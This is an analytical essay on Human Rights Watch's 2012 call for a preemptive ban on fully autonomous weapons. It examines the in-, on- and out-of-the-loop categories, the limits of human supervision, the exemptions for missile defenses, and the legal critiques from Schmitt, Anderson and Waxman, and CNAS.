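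Some evidence supports taking the supervision column seriously. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. The group's supporting article draws on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, in which drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation. Driving isn't air defense, and a trained operator who expects an attack may do better than a distracted driver, but half a second is only a sixth of that minimum.

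Phalanx raises the opposite problem when it fires at a helicopter. The supervisor may have more time than with a missile, but the target has a crew and might be civilian. By Malinowski's reasoning about the submarine, a human should approve that shot. Yet Human Rights Watch excluded Phalanx by name, as if it fired only at missiles, even though it described the gun as able to fire at aircraft and boats too. It also called these defenses "stationary," which fits C-RAM better than a gun on a moving warship.

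### What a better exclusion would need

Excluding C-RAM and similar systems from the ban was sensible, but calling them automatic was a poor justification. A better one is that they target incoming munitions. The ban was meant to keep human judgement in decisions to kill people, and deciding to shoot down a shell takes very little judgement. *Losing Humanity* came close to this argument when it described other robotic weapons as a greater threat partly because they could target humans, but it did not include the point in the definition or the recommendation.

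"Unmanned objects" would still be too broad for a treaty, because the term includes parked trucks and empty bridges. A robot that bombed empty trucks could kill a driver sleeping beside one, and it would have to weigh that risk much as a human commander would. The Harpy, which attacks radars, might also qualify for the exception, although people often work next to radars. The exception should cover munitions in flight, which are on their way to do damage and have nobody inside.

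Defining the target more narrowly doesn't remove the danger that the machine will mistake something else for it. An exemption for weapons that fire only at missiles would do little good if their software classified a returning jet as a missile, as the Patriot's did with the Tornado. The exemption therefore also has to limit the environment in which the weapons are used. A gun is much safer when no aircraft are allowed near it than when jets are landing beside it, even with the same software and supervisor.

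The ICRC's account of weapons already in use in 2014 combined these conditions. The ICRC observed that weapons able to select and attack targets on their own tended to have narrow tasks, attack vehicles and objects rather than people, and operate in simple, predictable places. It could use these limits to explain why the weapons caused less concern, without having to call them automatic. But some participants in its meeting doubted that anyone could ensure armies would keep the weapons within those limits.

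Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly reject a single standard of human control for every autonomous weapon. They suggest that milder forms of control might be enough for certain defensive systems and for other weapons in very limited environments. With this approach, Human Rights Watch could have admitted that C-RAM's operator can't judge each shot, while still requiring humans to decide where to place the gun, what it may fire at and when to switch it on. Singer had already observed that the human role in C-RAM was mainly in its initial programming.

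Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* has since made a similar exception to its five-second rule, which applies by default to lethal decisions about people or "platforms", such as ships and aircraft. The rule doesn't apply to C-RAM used against projectiles, or to devices on vehicles that destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. The article explains that in these cases physics sets the time available, and the target is a projectile already in flight. The longer report recommends a broader exemption for "time-critical defensive systems" in general. That phrase would probably cover a Patriot firing at what its crew believed to be a missile, so it could excuse the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew.

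Human Rights Watch could have avoided most of the confusion by adding a sentence to its recommendation, such as one saying that the ban does not apply to a system while it is intercepting munitions in flight, provided that its operators can either keep other aircraft clear of it or stop it from firing. The ordinary rule of proportionality would still cover the danger from shrapnel. Phalanx would be exempt when used against missiles but not when used against helicopters, though inspectors would have to check how a navy had set the gun. C-RAM would be exempt at a base that controlled its own airspace. At a busier base, Mantis would be exempt only if its operator could stop the guns, and Human Rights Watch had been unable to find out whether that was possible.

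## How did the categories support the call for a preemptive ban?

At the end of *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic recommended that all states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both through a binding treaty and through national laws and policies. They also asked states to review technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, from the beginning of development through testing. In its press release, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty that would "absolutely prohibit" the weapons.

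The ban would apply much earlier than most existing law. A commander breaks the laws of war by sending an unreliable robot into a crowded market, but under the ban a company would break the law by designing the robot, even if no army ever bought it. Wittes saw no need for this, since states already have to review their weapons and may not use a robot that can't comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) gives a fuller answer: existing law focuses on use, some countries do not review their weapons at all, and a ban might stigmatize the weapons enough to influence governments that never signed it.

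Schmitt agreed that early reviews were useful and noted that Article 36 already requires its parties to conduct them during development. But reviewers consider a weapon's intended use in the abstract, because they can't judge the proportionality of an attack that hasn't happened. He therefore doubted that reviews would hold back autonomous weapons as a class. If he was right, reviewers would need a prohibited category to compare each design with, which the loop definitions supplied.

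### Leaving armed drones out

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies why some causes become global campaigns, assessed *Losing Humanity* on the blog Duck of Minerva the day it appeared. She wrote that earlier concern about fully autonomous weapons had been mixed up with concern about drones, and that Human Rights Watch had "significantly honed" the issue by separating weapons with a human in, on and out of the loop and by focusing on protecting civilians.

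A committee of scientists and philosophers had already proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010, and the campaign group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Carpenter expected Human Rights Watch to have more effect because her research had found that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross best explained which weapons campaigns became prominent.

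Separating out-of-the-loop weapons from drones made the proposed treaty much easier to sign. The United States could have accepted the ban and kept flying its Predator drones, because a person decided when each one fired.

Human Rights Watch could also offer drones as an alternative. In his exchange with Wittes, Malinowski accepted that robots have advantages for civilians. They don't panic, tire or get angry, and they can move closer to a target to check it because they have no life to lose. But he argued that a remotely controlled robot has the same advantages, so there is no reason to remove the human who decides whether to shoot.

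This put the burden on critics to name a benefit that comes only from removing the human. Wittes suggested a Hellfire missile that would steer itself into the ground if, after launch, it calculated a greater risk to civilians than the people who fired it had accepted. The idea is appealing, but the ban would probably not affect such a missile, because a person would still order the attack and the missile could only cancel it. Wittes treated deciding not to fire as equivalent to deciding to fire, but the two have very different consequences for people near the target.

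Leaving drones out also had a drawback. A reader of Carpenter's post, whom she addressed as Mark, wanted restrictions on drones too. He warned that a campaign based on civilian protection would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI, and would produce codes of ethics and cautious deployment instead of a global convention. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners often use the part of an argument most likely to persuade a particular audience. Mark was at least right about the debates, since much of the later argument between Human Rights Watch and its critics was about what computers would eventually be able to do.

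### Banning a weapon before it exists

Human Rights Watch called the ban preemptive because it said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Steve Goose, who directed its arms division, argued for acting early because it would become harder to persuade countries to give up the technology as they invested more in it. A ban adopted before the weapons existed would not require armies to scrap any, and manufacturers would not yet have a product to defend.

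Schmitt agreed that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but he saw this as a reason against a preemptive ban. He thought that governments knew too little about the weapons to judge them, and that they would not seriously consider a ban until they knew more. He also noted that there was little precedent for banning a weapon before anyone had fielded it.

Malinowski cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, as a precedent. It shows that governments will sometimes give up a weapon before it enters wide service. But the protocol prohibits only the use and transfer of these lasers, while Human Rights Watch was asking states to prohibit development and production as well.

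The out-of-the-loop class was also probably not empty in 2012, since the Harpy already fitted the definition. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, remarked that weapons of this kind were "already possible in some very limited forms". The limited-supervision rule makes it even harder to defend calling the class empty, because the rule also describes a Patriot in automatic mode with a crew that can't keep up. Human Rights Watch could call the class empty only by leaving out missile defenses. A ban would therefore have been preemptive for a robot that hunts people through a town, but not for every weapon the definition covered.

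### Existing weapons as precursors

Human Rights Watch drew its evidence that the danger was real from weapons outside the class it wanted to ban. It presented drones, sentry guns and missile defenses as precursors that showed a push toward greater autonomy, and called the missile defenses "one step on the road to autonomy". This turned the three categories into stages of development, with the human moving from in the loop to on it and eventually out of it.

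Human Rights Watch had good reason to expect this, given the US Air Force's plan to move people onto the loop and the guarded remarks of Israeli and British officers about the Sentry Tech and Taranis. These statements show that armed forces wanted to keep the option open, but not that they planned to use it.

Weapons don't always move toward greater autonomy, either. Phalanx had been in service for more than 30 years without becoming a mobile robot that searched for people. Some weapons have even come under closer human control. DODAAM added a password to the Super aEgis II, and in 2003 the US Air Force began approving every Patriot launch. The precursors are therefore better evidence that armies could soon field fully autonomous weapons than that they inevitably would.

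Anderson and Waxman also expected automation to gradually reduce the human's role in firing. They disagreed with Human Rights Watch about the remedy, partly because they thought no clear break point would ever appear. They also noted that autonomous weapons would use much the same technology as civilian machines and other military systems. If the same software steers a delivery van and helps a robot find its target, an inspector would struggle to decide which project to stop.

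In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, a reply that Anderson and Waxman (2012) published in full, Malinowski answered that blinding lasers had also shared their technology with harmless products. That is true, but a ban on only the use and transfer of a laser doesn't require states to inspect laboratories. A ban on developing autonomous weapons would require someone to look at unfinished software and decide what it was for.

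Human Rights Watch also treated the Predator as acceptable enough to stay outside the ban while using it to show why a ban was urgent. These uses are consistent, because an acceptable weapon can make a worse one easier to build. But drone owners had to guess how far they could improve their aircraft before they were developing something illegal. Early reviews of components might have caught some upgrades that crossed the boundary, provided that the reviewers knew where it lay.

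### Closing off the nominal supervisor

"Losing Humanity" counted on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to be effective, so its proposed ban covered them too. Otherwise, a government could evade the ban by adding a stop button to a prohibited robot and assigning an operator who had no real chance of using it in time.

Anderson and Waxman (2017) understood the definition this way in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*. They wrote that autonomy depends on whether a human operator "realistically is able to override" the machine, and they thought the Pentagon shared this view. Their description fits Human Rights Watch's definition much better than the Pentagon's.

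In January 2013, in a post published by Wittes, Malinowski proposed a simpler rule that would ban lethal force without a "man in the loop". This would also ban lethal weapons supervised in name only, since even excellent supervision would not be enough. But it would ban far more than *Losing Humanity* had proposed, including lethal weapons whose supervisors had plenty of time to intervene.

Malinowski overstated what the Pentagon had done when he added that it had just adopted such a rule. The 2012 directive permitted supervised weapons for local defense. According to Schmitt, it also allowed officials to approve other autonomous weapons through two high-level reviews, one before development and another before fielding.

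### Do the reasons for the ban apply to poorly supervised weapons?

The ban should cover poorly supervised weapons only if the reasons for banning unsupervised weapons also apply to them. Human Rights Watch's main reasons concerned distinction, proportionality, compassion and accountability, and each depended on something a human contributes to an attack. A useful test case is the invented system of 40 aircraft over a crowded city, whose single operator has time to check one attack in 20.

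**Distinction.** Human Rights Watch argued that telling a fighter from a civilian takes more than good sensors, because soldiers also judge people's intentions from their tone of voice, facial expressions and body language. Nobody looks for these clues in the 19 attacks that the operator doesn't check, so the argument applies to them as strongly as it would if there were no operator.

It may even apply to the twentieth, since an operator watching a picture from the air can't hear anyone's voice. Schmitt made a similar point about pilots, who often attack targets too far away to see. Nobody seriously claims that their aircraft are unlawful for that reason. So the argument depends on what the human can perceive. An operator who sees only a blurred shape may add little protection, however much time they have.

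Schmitt thought people could make much of the proportionality judgement in advance. They could decide how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify, program a very cautious limit, and let the software raise the limit if it found a group of tanks. He admitted that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future. Human Rights Watch replied that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack, and that an attack has to be proportionate when it happens. By then, civilians the programmer could not have foreseen, such as a wedding party, may have arrived next to the tanks.

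An operator with 15 seconds may have time to recognize a tank but not to find out who lives in the house behind it. The same supervision can therefore be enough to judge distinction but far too brief to judge proportionality. Human Rights Watch did not specify which of these judgements a supervisor must have time to make. If supervisors must have time for both, many weapons that seem well supervised would fall under the ban.

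The argument also has a moral side. Wittes imagined a small robot that hovers near a terrorist leader humans have already chosen to kill and waits for the split second when the man's family is out of range. Malinowski accepted that such a strike could be lawful even if it killed civilians, but asked how people would feel if they learned a computer had judged the death of someone they loved to be proportionate. The same question applies to the families of those killed in the 19 unchecked attacks, and the operator's presence would do little to comfort them.

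On compassion, Malinowski called the capacity to refuse orders perhaps the most irreplaceable quality of human soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that his troops won't fire on a crowd, but robots would remove that worry. Schmitt answered that emotions also drive people to commit atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans.

In its 2014 paper, Human Rights Watch cited the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that usually only 15 to 20 percent of American troops in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had the data for those figures, so they are weak support.

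An operator who can't check the targets can still refuse to launch the aircraft, or can recall them after seeing the first bodies. But the dictator needs only one loyal operator instead of 40 crews, and an unsupervised weapon also needs someone to launch it. The argument therefore depends mostly on how many people must cooperate in an attack, and a large swarm needs very few even if its supervisor is diligent.

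The accountability argument applies least well to weapons that are poorly supervised. Human Rights Watch hoped that keeping people in the decision would make it easier to identify someone to hold accountable. If one of the 40 aircraft hits a bus, investigators will easily identify an operator who had a stop button and didn't press it, but they may then blame that operator for something nobody could have prevented. After the Patriot shot down the F-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer who, in Hawley's view, was being judged with hindsight.

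"Losing Humanity" seems to overlook on-the-loop weapons with very limited human supervision when it discusses accountability. On page 44, it describes fully autonomous weapons as "by definition" free of human supervision, but its definition on page 2 includes these supervised weapons. This was probably careless drafting, and adding "effective" before "human supervision" would have fixed it. Still, a government that wanted a loophole could have quoted page 44 to argue that any supervisor, however overworked, keeps a weapon outside the ban.

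Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) handles the problem better. It describes weapons that "by definition would have the capacity to act autonomously", which is also true of the 40 aircraft. It adds that a commander might know that a robot could do something unlawful and still be unable to prevent it, for instance because it "acted too fast to be stopped". This describes the overloaded operator well. People are involved, but it is difficult to find one whom it would be fair to punish.

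Schmitt argued that if a weapon can't tell civilians from fighters, anyone who uses it or orders its use where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. By that reasoning, whoever assigned one operator to 40 such aircraft over a city would be more suitable to prosecute than the operator. Human Rights Watch accepted that courts could punish a commander who intentionally used a clearly unsuitable weapon, but it worried about a robot that passes its tests, is sent to a suitable place and then does something nobody expected. That gap in accountability is real, but narrower than the press release implied. Some of the other obstacles that Human Rights Watch listed, such as governments' immunity from lawsuits over their weapons, would also apply after an attack by a human crew.

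### Unlawful weapons and unlawful use

Schmitt's more basic objection was that autonomy alone would not make a weapon unlawful, even if every criticism of the machines' abilities were correct. His examples of the Scud and the tank formation in the desert rest on the legal test that a weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if, given its intended use, an army could never use it against lawful targets alone.

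Whether a weapon passes the test depends on its design. An autonomous gun built to shoot people in cities must be able to tell civilians from fighters, or it is unlawful from the start. A gun that lacks this ability could still be lawful if its makers intended it for places without civilians, such as stretches of ocean far from shipping routes. Its range or programming would have to keep it out of populated areas. Neither result depends on the gun's loop category. The 40 aircraft could likewise be lawful over an empty sea, no matter how inattentive their operator was.

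Schmitt added that *Losing Humanity* had neglected the duty to take precautions. An attacker who can choose between weapons has to use the one likely to harm the fewest civilians, if it would work as well and would not put its operator at significant risk. An army would therefore have to use a human-controlled weapon instead of an autonomous one whenever the human-controlled weapon met those conditions and would do less harm. But the autonomous weapon could sometimes be the less harmful option, and a ban would then force the army to use the more harmful weapon.

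Most of this is persuasive as an account of existing law. Human Rights Watch's best legal reply was the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. If the public conscience rejects machines that decide to kill, autonomy itself might be unlawful, even in a desert. Schmitt thought the clause applied only where the law had gaps, and he saw hardly any left. Human Rights Watch answered that no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed the weapons, but one survey in one country is weak evidence of what humanity's conscience requires.

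Human Rights Watch's better answer was to concede that some uses might be lawful but argue that armies would not limit themselves to those uses. Before states banned cluster munitions in 2008, defenders of those weapons had also described a lawful attack on a military target in an empty desert. Armies had nevertheless used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Once an army has a weapon, a commander under pressure may use it near civilians. This also weakens Schmitt's point about precautions, because precautions protect civilians only if the user obeys the law.

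The history of Phalanx and similar weapons is a poor guide to a robot built to hunt fighters in a town. Despite their automation, these weapons had mostly been used in narrow roles for decades, but a short-range naval gun is useless for hunting fighters in a town.

Malinowski strengthened the argument by considering which weapons would arrive first. He wrote that even if computers could one day reliably tell fighters from civilians, states would be able to build battlefield-ready autonomous weapons far sooner. If a rival of the United States fielded one of these early weapons, the Pentagon would face enormous pressure to do the same, whether or not its lawyers were satisfied. By the time better software arrived, armies and manufacturers would depend on the earlier weapons.

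This is a good reply to Schmitt because it only requires machines to be incapable when armies start buying them, not forever.

The weakness of a treaty ban is that the states most likely to field bad weapons are also the least likely to obey it. Anderson and Waxman made this point about Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons in Syria, which they thought American threats, rather than the Chemical Weapons Convention, were restraining him from using. This was an unfair test, because Syria had not joined the convention at the time. But Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its government had used sarin in 2017. Malinowski answered that only major industrial countries could mass-produce advanced robots, and that even Russia and China generally respected binding rules on producing and exporting weapons. The case for a treaty depends heavily on that judgement, but he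 offered no evidence for it.

### The forecasts of 2012

The experts forecast full autonomy within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. That was too late by Human Rights Watch's own definition, which the Harpy already met in 2012. If the experts meant a robot soldier that could replace a person in most kinds of fighting, the forecast dates are still years away.

The doubts about artificial intelligence have held up less well. Malinowski wrote that most technical experts strongly doubted machines would ever manage "subtle and adaptive reasoning" in complex battles. He mocked the idea that a robot able to sort colored pills was close to telling fighters from civilians. Anderson and Waxman thought it unwise to decide in 2012 what targeting technology could do a generation later, and they were right. As of December 2026, AI systems can reason through problems that few people in 2012 expected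 machines to solve so soon, which makes it much harder to argue that machines will never manage such reasoning in battle.

However, better reasoning doesn't by itself give a weapon a clear view of a street or the ability to recognize a fighter posing as a farmer. The radar signal that guides a Harpy, for example, carries no information about who is standing next to the radar. Better reasoning also doesn't mean that armies will wait for the best software before they buy. So far, Malinowski's prediction about the order of events has held up better than the experts' doubts.

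## Can a clear line be drawn between supervised and unsupervised weapons?

A government that accepted every reason for the ban would still need to know which weapons it was giving up. Human Rights Watch drew the line within the supervised category, at the point where supervision becomes too limited to matter, but did not say where that point was. Some critics thought nobody could identify it, either because human control fades gradually or because every weapon is ultimately under some human's command.

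### Small steps

Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, in a draft dated April 2012, made the argument about gradual change seven months before *Losing Humanity* appeared. It describes an imagined small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city with snipers. At first the robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack on its own and the operator can only veto it. Then the army realizes that an enemy could jam or hack the link to the operator. One remedy is to cut the link and leave the robot to follow its programming. A 2013 version of the essay added a stage in which the robot fires on its own but asks for permission if it expects civilian harm above a certain level.

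In this account, nobody sets out to build an autonomous weapon, and each change is made to solve some other problem, such as jamming or slow reactions. When Human Rights Watch published its report, Anderson and Waxman replied that they did not expect any "determinate, ascertainable break-point" between human-controlled and machine-controlled systems. In their April draft, they had already called agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon "unattainable".

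The draft also explains why it does not treat the chemical and biological weapons treaties as useful models. States already agreed on what those weapons were, so the treaties could concentrate on ingredients that also have lawful industrial uses. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would first have to settle what they were prohibiting, while the technology kept changing. The limited-supervision rule increases this difference because negotiators would have to agree about operators as well as machines.

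In a December 2012 reply that Anderson and Waxman published, Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch accepted that the weapons would probably advance gradually but said that people could still identify a break point. He was sure that the US military understood the difference between a human and a machine making life-or-death decisions.

Malinowski gave little support for this, but the story of the scout robot supports him quite well. If the operator does nothing, the robot doesn't fire in the first version but does in the second. There is no halfway version, because an engineer has to program one or the other.

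Once a weapon can fire unless an operator vetoes it, supervision can weaken gradually. The time for a veto can shrink from a minute to ten seconds to one second, and an operator who watched one robot may end up watching thirty. Human Rights Watch put its boundary somewhere within this gradual change, which is where Anderson and Waxman's objection is strongest.

Armed forces have also drawn clear lines for their own use. The April draft notes that Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, has four levels of human control, including a "casualty" mode in which it acts without human intervention. Crews need such distinctions because not knowing what a system will do if they don't intervene can be fatal, as the loss of the F-18 in 2003 showed.

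Anderson and Waxman wanted governments to build up shared standards through national weapons reviews instead of a treaty, with "special scrutiny" for systems that select and attack targets autonomously. Reviewers would have to decide which systems those were, as the treaty's negotiators would. A mistake would matter less under their proposal, since a wrongly classified weapon would get an extra review and not become illegal.

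Anderson and Waxman were closer to Human Rights Watch on poor supervision than their opposition to the ban suggests. They listed among the dangers a mistaken belief that an operator can stay "on the loop" when there is too little time or information for a meaningful decision. They wrote that if operators can't do their job, a system that people believe to be only partly automated might be "effectively autonomous". But they doubted that states could agree on when supervision becomes worthless.

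### Weapons and the chain of command

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a different objection on its blog two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. *Rage Against the Machines* (2012) called the distinction between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons "totally arbitrary". It argued that people design and order every mission, so no weapon can take humans out of the loop unless it has its own command structure.

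That is true of missions but not of individual attacks. An officer who launches a Harpy chooses the area it will search, but can't stop it from diving at a radar next to a school. An officer supervising an on-the-loop drone can stop such an attack if there is time, which could protect the people in the school.

The blogger relied on the same distinction elsewhere in the post, arguing that a robot committing war crimes would be easier to deal with than a murderous soldier because its commander could override it or destroy it remotely. The commander can do this only if they know what the robot is doing and still have a link to it. The blogger also defended the ban on biological weapons, partly by arguing that they go on working "with no possible human input" once released.

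The post makes a better argument about artillery. Gunners often lack the information to judge whether their target is lawful, and so does the pilot of an F-16 flying at hundreds of miles an hour. They rely on the people who chose the target or who are watching it from the ground. So the person who judges an attack doesn't have to be the one who fires. The 2012 definition of supervision, with its single "human operator", doesn't make this clear. Still, when the system works, somebody has considered the gunners' target before the shells land, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon may attack something that no human has considered.

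The blogger also doubted that any commander would want a weapon less responsive than a human subordinate. Anderson and Waxman's scout robot suggests why one might, since a robot that has to wait for orders is useless when the enemy jams its communications. When Anderson's *Human Rights Watch Report on Autonomous Weapons* called a sweeping ban "unworkable in practice", a reader named Howard Gilbert commented that the sea mine was technically a fully autonomous weapon and had existed since the Civil War. Gilbert was making fun of the campaign, but his example is also a good answer to the blogger, since a mine waits for a ship and explodes without further orders.

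### How CNAS misread the ban

The first paragraph of the CNAS post says that Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty banning both weapons that an operator can override and weapons that need no human input. Such a treaty would ban every on-the-loop weapon, but Human Rights Watch had proposed banning only those with too little supervision.

The mistake also undermines the blogger's main complaint. If the ban had covered both classes completely, an arbitrary line between them would hardly have mattered, because weapons on either side would have been illegal. The important boundary would have been between in-the-loop and on-the-loop weapons.

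The wording on page 2 made the mistake easy. Just after the definitions, Human Rights Watch applied the term "fully autonomous weapon" to out-of-the-loop weapons and also to "those that allow a human on the loop", followed by a comma and a qualification about limited supervision. A reader who stops before the qualification will read the sentence as the blogger did. Even a reader who reaches it could take it to mean that supervision of on-the-loop weapons is always too limited. The examples on pages 46 and 47 rule out that reading, but they come more than forty pages later.

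The press release could have misled readers in the opposite direction. It described the weapons as able to choose and fire on targets "without human intervention" (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which suggests that the ban would cover no supervised weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher came to roughly that conclusion in their legal critique. Human Rights Watch could have prevented both misreadings by writing that, among on-the-loop weapons, the ban covered only those whose supervisors have no realistic chance to stop an attack.

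### "Supervised at some level"

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, raises a further objection by stating that all autonomous systems "are supervised by human operators at some level". The report is dated four months before "Losing Humanity". Schmitt quoted the statement in February 2013 to dispel what he saw as a myth that countries were planning machines that would hunt people without restrictions. He expected autonomous weapons to attack only targets that met preset criteria, within an area chosen by human operators.

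The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) explains that the board wanted the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively", and that by autonomy it meant automating a particular function within programmed limits. The board was not writing about a ban. It included the sentence about supervision so that readers would not think it wanted computers to take uncontrolled action.

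If setting limits in advance counts as supervision, the Harpy is a supervised weapon and so is a sea mine. A weapon can then be called supervised even if nobody can stop an attack that is going wrong. Schmitt himself used the term more narrowly when he classified weapons. He called the Patriot and Aegis "human-supervised" and wrote that the United States was not fielding any fully autonomous weapons. He could not have distinguished supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones if supervision "at some level" were enough.

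The board's next sentence is more helpful to Human Rights Watch. The board advises designers to consider how the human and the system work together, rather than treat autonomy as a property of the unmanned vehicle alone. The limited-supervision rule also takes both into account, since the status of the 40 aircraft in the earlier example depends on their operator's workload as well as their software. But if the board is right, nobody can tell how well a weapon is supervised by examining only the weapon.

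### One sentry gun under two rules

Malinowski instead proposed banning any lethal force without a "man in the loop". In the January 2013 post that Wittes published, he argued that a ban would be simpler than regulation because "we would know where to draw the line". Another contributor to the debate had suggested that a robot might lawfully identify enemy soldiers by their uniforms and insignia. Malinowski replied that it might meet children wearing jackets taken from dead soldiers, or an enemy who had switched to pickup trucks while civilians were also fleeing in pickups. He argued that if the participants in a calm debate struggled to define a robot's functions, officials would find it much harder to write rules for every battlefield.

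He had already said that shooting down missiles was not the issue, so his rule mainly concerns weapons that fire on people. His rule is stricter on those weapons than the one in *Losing Humanity*.

The two rules treat the sentry gun at the edge of the base differently, even if the army supervises it as well as anyone could reasonably ask. Suppose the gun sends a clear picture to a rested soldier who watches no other gun. It then waits a full minute and fires unless the soldier presses the override. If the link fails, it doesn't fire. The limited-supervision rule would allow this gun because the soldier has plenty of time to judge and stop each attack, but Malinowski's rule would ban it because it can kill someone without a command.

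| How the sentry gun works | Limited-supervision rule | "Man in the loop" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only on command, and the soldier checks every target | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fires only on command, but the soldier approves every target without looking | Allowed by the wording on page 2 | Allowed on a literal reading |
| Fires after a minute unless an attentive soldier stops it | Allowed | Banned |
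| Fires after three seconds unless the soldier stops it | Banned | Banned |
| Fires with nobody watching | Banned | Banned |

The rules disagree only about the well-supervised gun, so the choice between them depends largely on whether that gun is safe enough to allow.

Suppose the gun detects 1,000 people a year, of whom 990 are harmless and 10 are attackers. The soldier always judges correctly when looking at the screen, but misses one alert in 200 because of a phone call or a coughing fit. If the gun fires unless stopped, it will shoot about five harmless people a year. If it fires only on command, the same lapses will let about one attacker past the gun every 20 years, and the base probably has other defenses.

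Malinowski's rule therefore has an advantage besides simplicity. Even good supervisors have lapses, but if the gun can't fire without a command, those lapses won't kill people who happen to walk past the fence. The case for the rule is weaker during an assault, when most of the people approaching are attackers and the soldier at the screen may be dead. An army would then badly want a gun that keeps firing without a command, and some of its troops might die because the rule forbade one.

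Customers for the Super aEgis II seem to have accepted that restriction, if DODAAM was right that they all chose the password mode.

The limited-supervision rule still fits the ban's purpose better in one respect. Human Rights Watch wanted human judgement in decisions to kill, and a soldier who has a minute to decide and a clear picture can provide it. Malinowski's rule bans that soldier's gun but allows one whose operator approves everything without looking. However, officials can apply Malinowski's rule without measuring how good the supervision is.

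Even so, the rule is less clear than it sounds, because arms makers also use "man in the loop" for weapons whose operator can only abort an attack. Malinowski himself wrongly believed that the Pentagon's directive had adopted the rule.

Other campaigners read the directive very differently. *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), describes it as giving "clearance for the development of autonomous weapons". Because two opponents of killer robots disagreed this much about one short policy, a treaty would have to define Malinowski's phrase. The definition could, for example, prohibit a weapon from firing on a person when its operator does nothing.

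The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's later *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes autonomous weapons differently, as weapons that select and apply force to targets based on input from sensors rather than from humans. By that description, the sentry gun with the one-minute delay is autonomous even if the soldier watches it carefully.

### Vague boundaries in other treaties

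A vague boundary isn't by itself a reason to reject a prohibition. The soldier's supervision doesn't become adequate at any particular second between three and sixty, but a three-second delay is plainly too short for someone who needs five seconds to recognize a fishing rod. States can ban weapons whose supervision is plainly inadequate and debate the less clear cases.

Even the chemical weapons treaty, which Anderson and Waxman considered well defined, has disputed cases. It forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters. The CNAS blogger complained that armies use such gases, and white phosphorus, when it suits them. White phosphorus is a harder case because armies also use it to make smoke, but none of these arguments casts doubt on the ban on sarin.

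States can also simply choose a number. Anderson and Waxman mention the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain exploding or burning projectiles lighter than 400 grams because they caused unnecessary suffering. A projectile of 399 grams wounds people in much the same way as one of 401, but weighing it shows whether it is legal. A treaty on supervised weapons could likewise set a minimum delay before firing, or a maximum number of weapons per operator. It would allow some badly supervised weapons and ban some well-supervised ones, because supervision depends on more than time and numbers. Such a limit could still save lives, though the CNAS blogger would have been right to call it arbitrary.

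Malinowski's comparison with blinding lasers suggests classifying weapons by their intended use. The 1995 protocol covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so a rangefinder that happens to damage someone's eyes falls outside it. Defining the weapons by purpose spared negotiators from having to set a limit on laser power. This approach works less well for supervision, because a company may sincerely design a gun for an attentive soldier to supervise, but the army that buys it may assign someone who is exhausted.

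### The cost to designers and inspectors

Vagueness does the most harm before a weapon enters service. An engineer designing the sentry gun has to decide how long it will wait, what the soldier will see and how many guns will share a screen. If the law forbids any shot at a person without a command, the engineer knows from the start what to build. Under the limited-supervision rule, the engineer has to predict how well soldiers will perform and then test the gun with real crews. Companies may leave that until late, as Raytheon did with the Patriot.

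By then, the company and the army have good reasons to avoid finding problems. Anderson and Waxman warned that once engineers have settled a design and a country has invested heavily in it, legal review could become a matter of justifying the weapon. A vague rule makes that easier, because the supervision will usually be adequate under some reading of the rule. It also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since a firm that leaves a wide safety margin may lose the contract to a rival that promises one operator can supervise twice as many guns.

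Inspectors would have similar trouble. To check whether a gun needs a command, they could put a dummy in front of it, ask the operator to do nothing, and see whether it fires, which might take an afternoon. To check whether supervision is adequate, they would have to time the delay, study the screen and find out how many alerts a soldier handles on a busy night, which the army may not know until there is a war. The army could also put its best crew at the screen on the day of the visit. Either kind of inspection could miss a software setting that the army changes afterwards.

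A presumption could combine some of the benefits of both rules. Anderson and Waxman describe a treaty that would presume certain levels of automation permissible or impermissible for particular kinds of operation, though they do not recommend it as a first step. States could presume that any weapon able to fire on a person without a command is illegal, and allow an exception if its owner shows, in trials with ordinary crews under a realistic workload, that supervisors reliably stop bad attacks. The army with the one-minute sentry gun would then have to produce the evidence, instead of inspectors having to look for it. The army might still rig the trials, but it would have to test the gun with soldiers before deploying it at the fence.

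## What happened to the categories after 2012?

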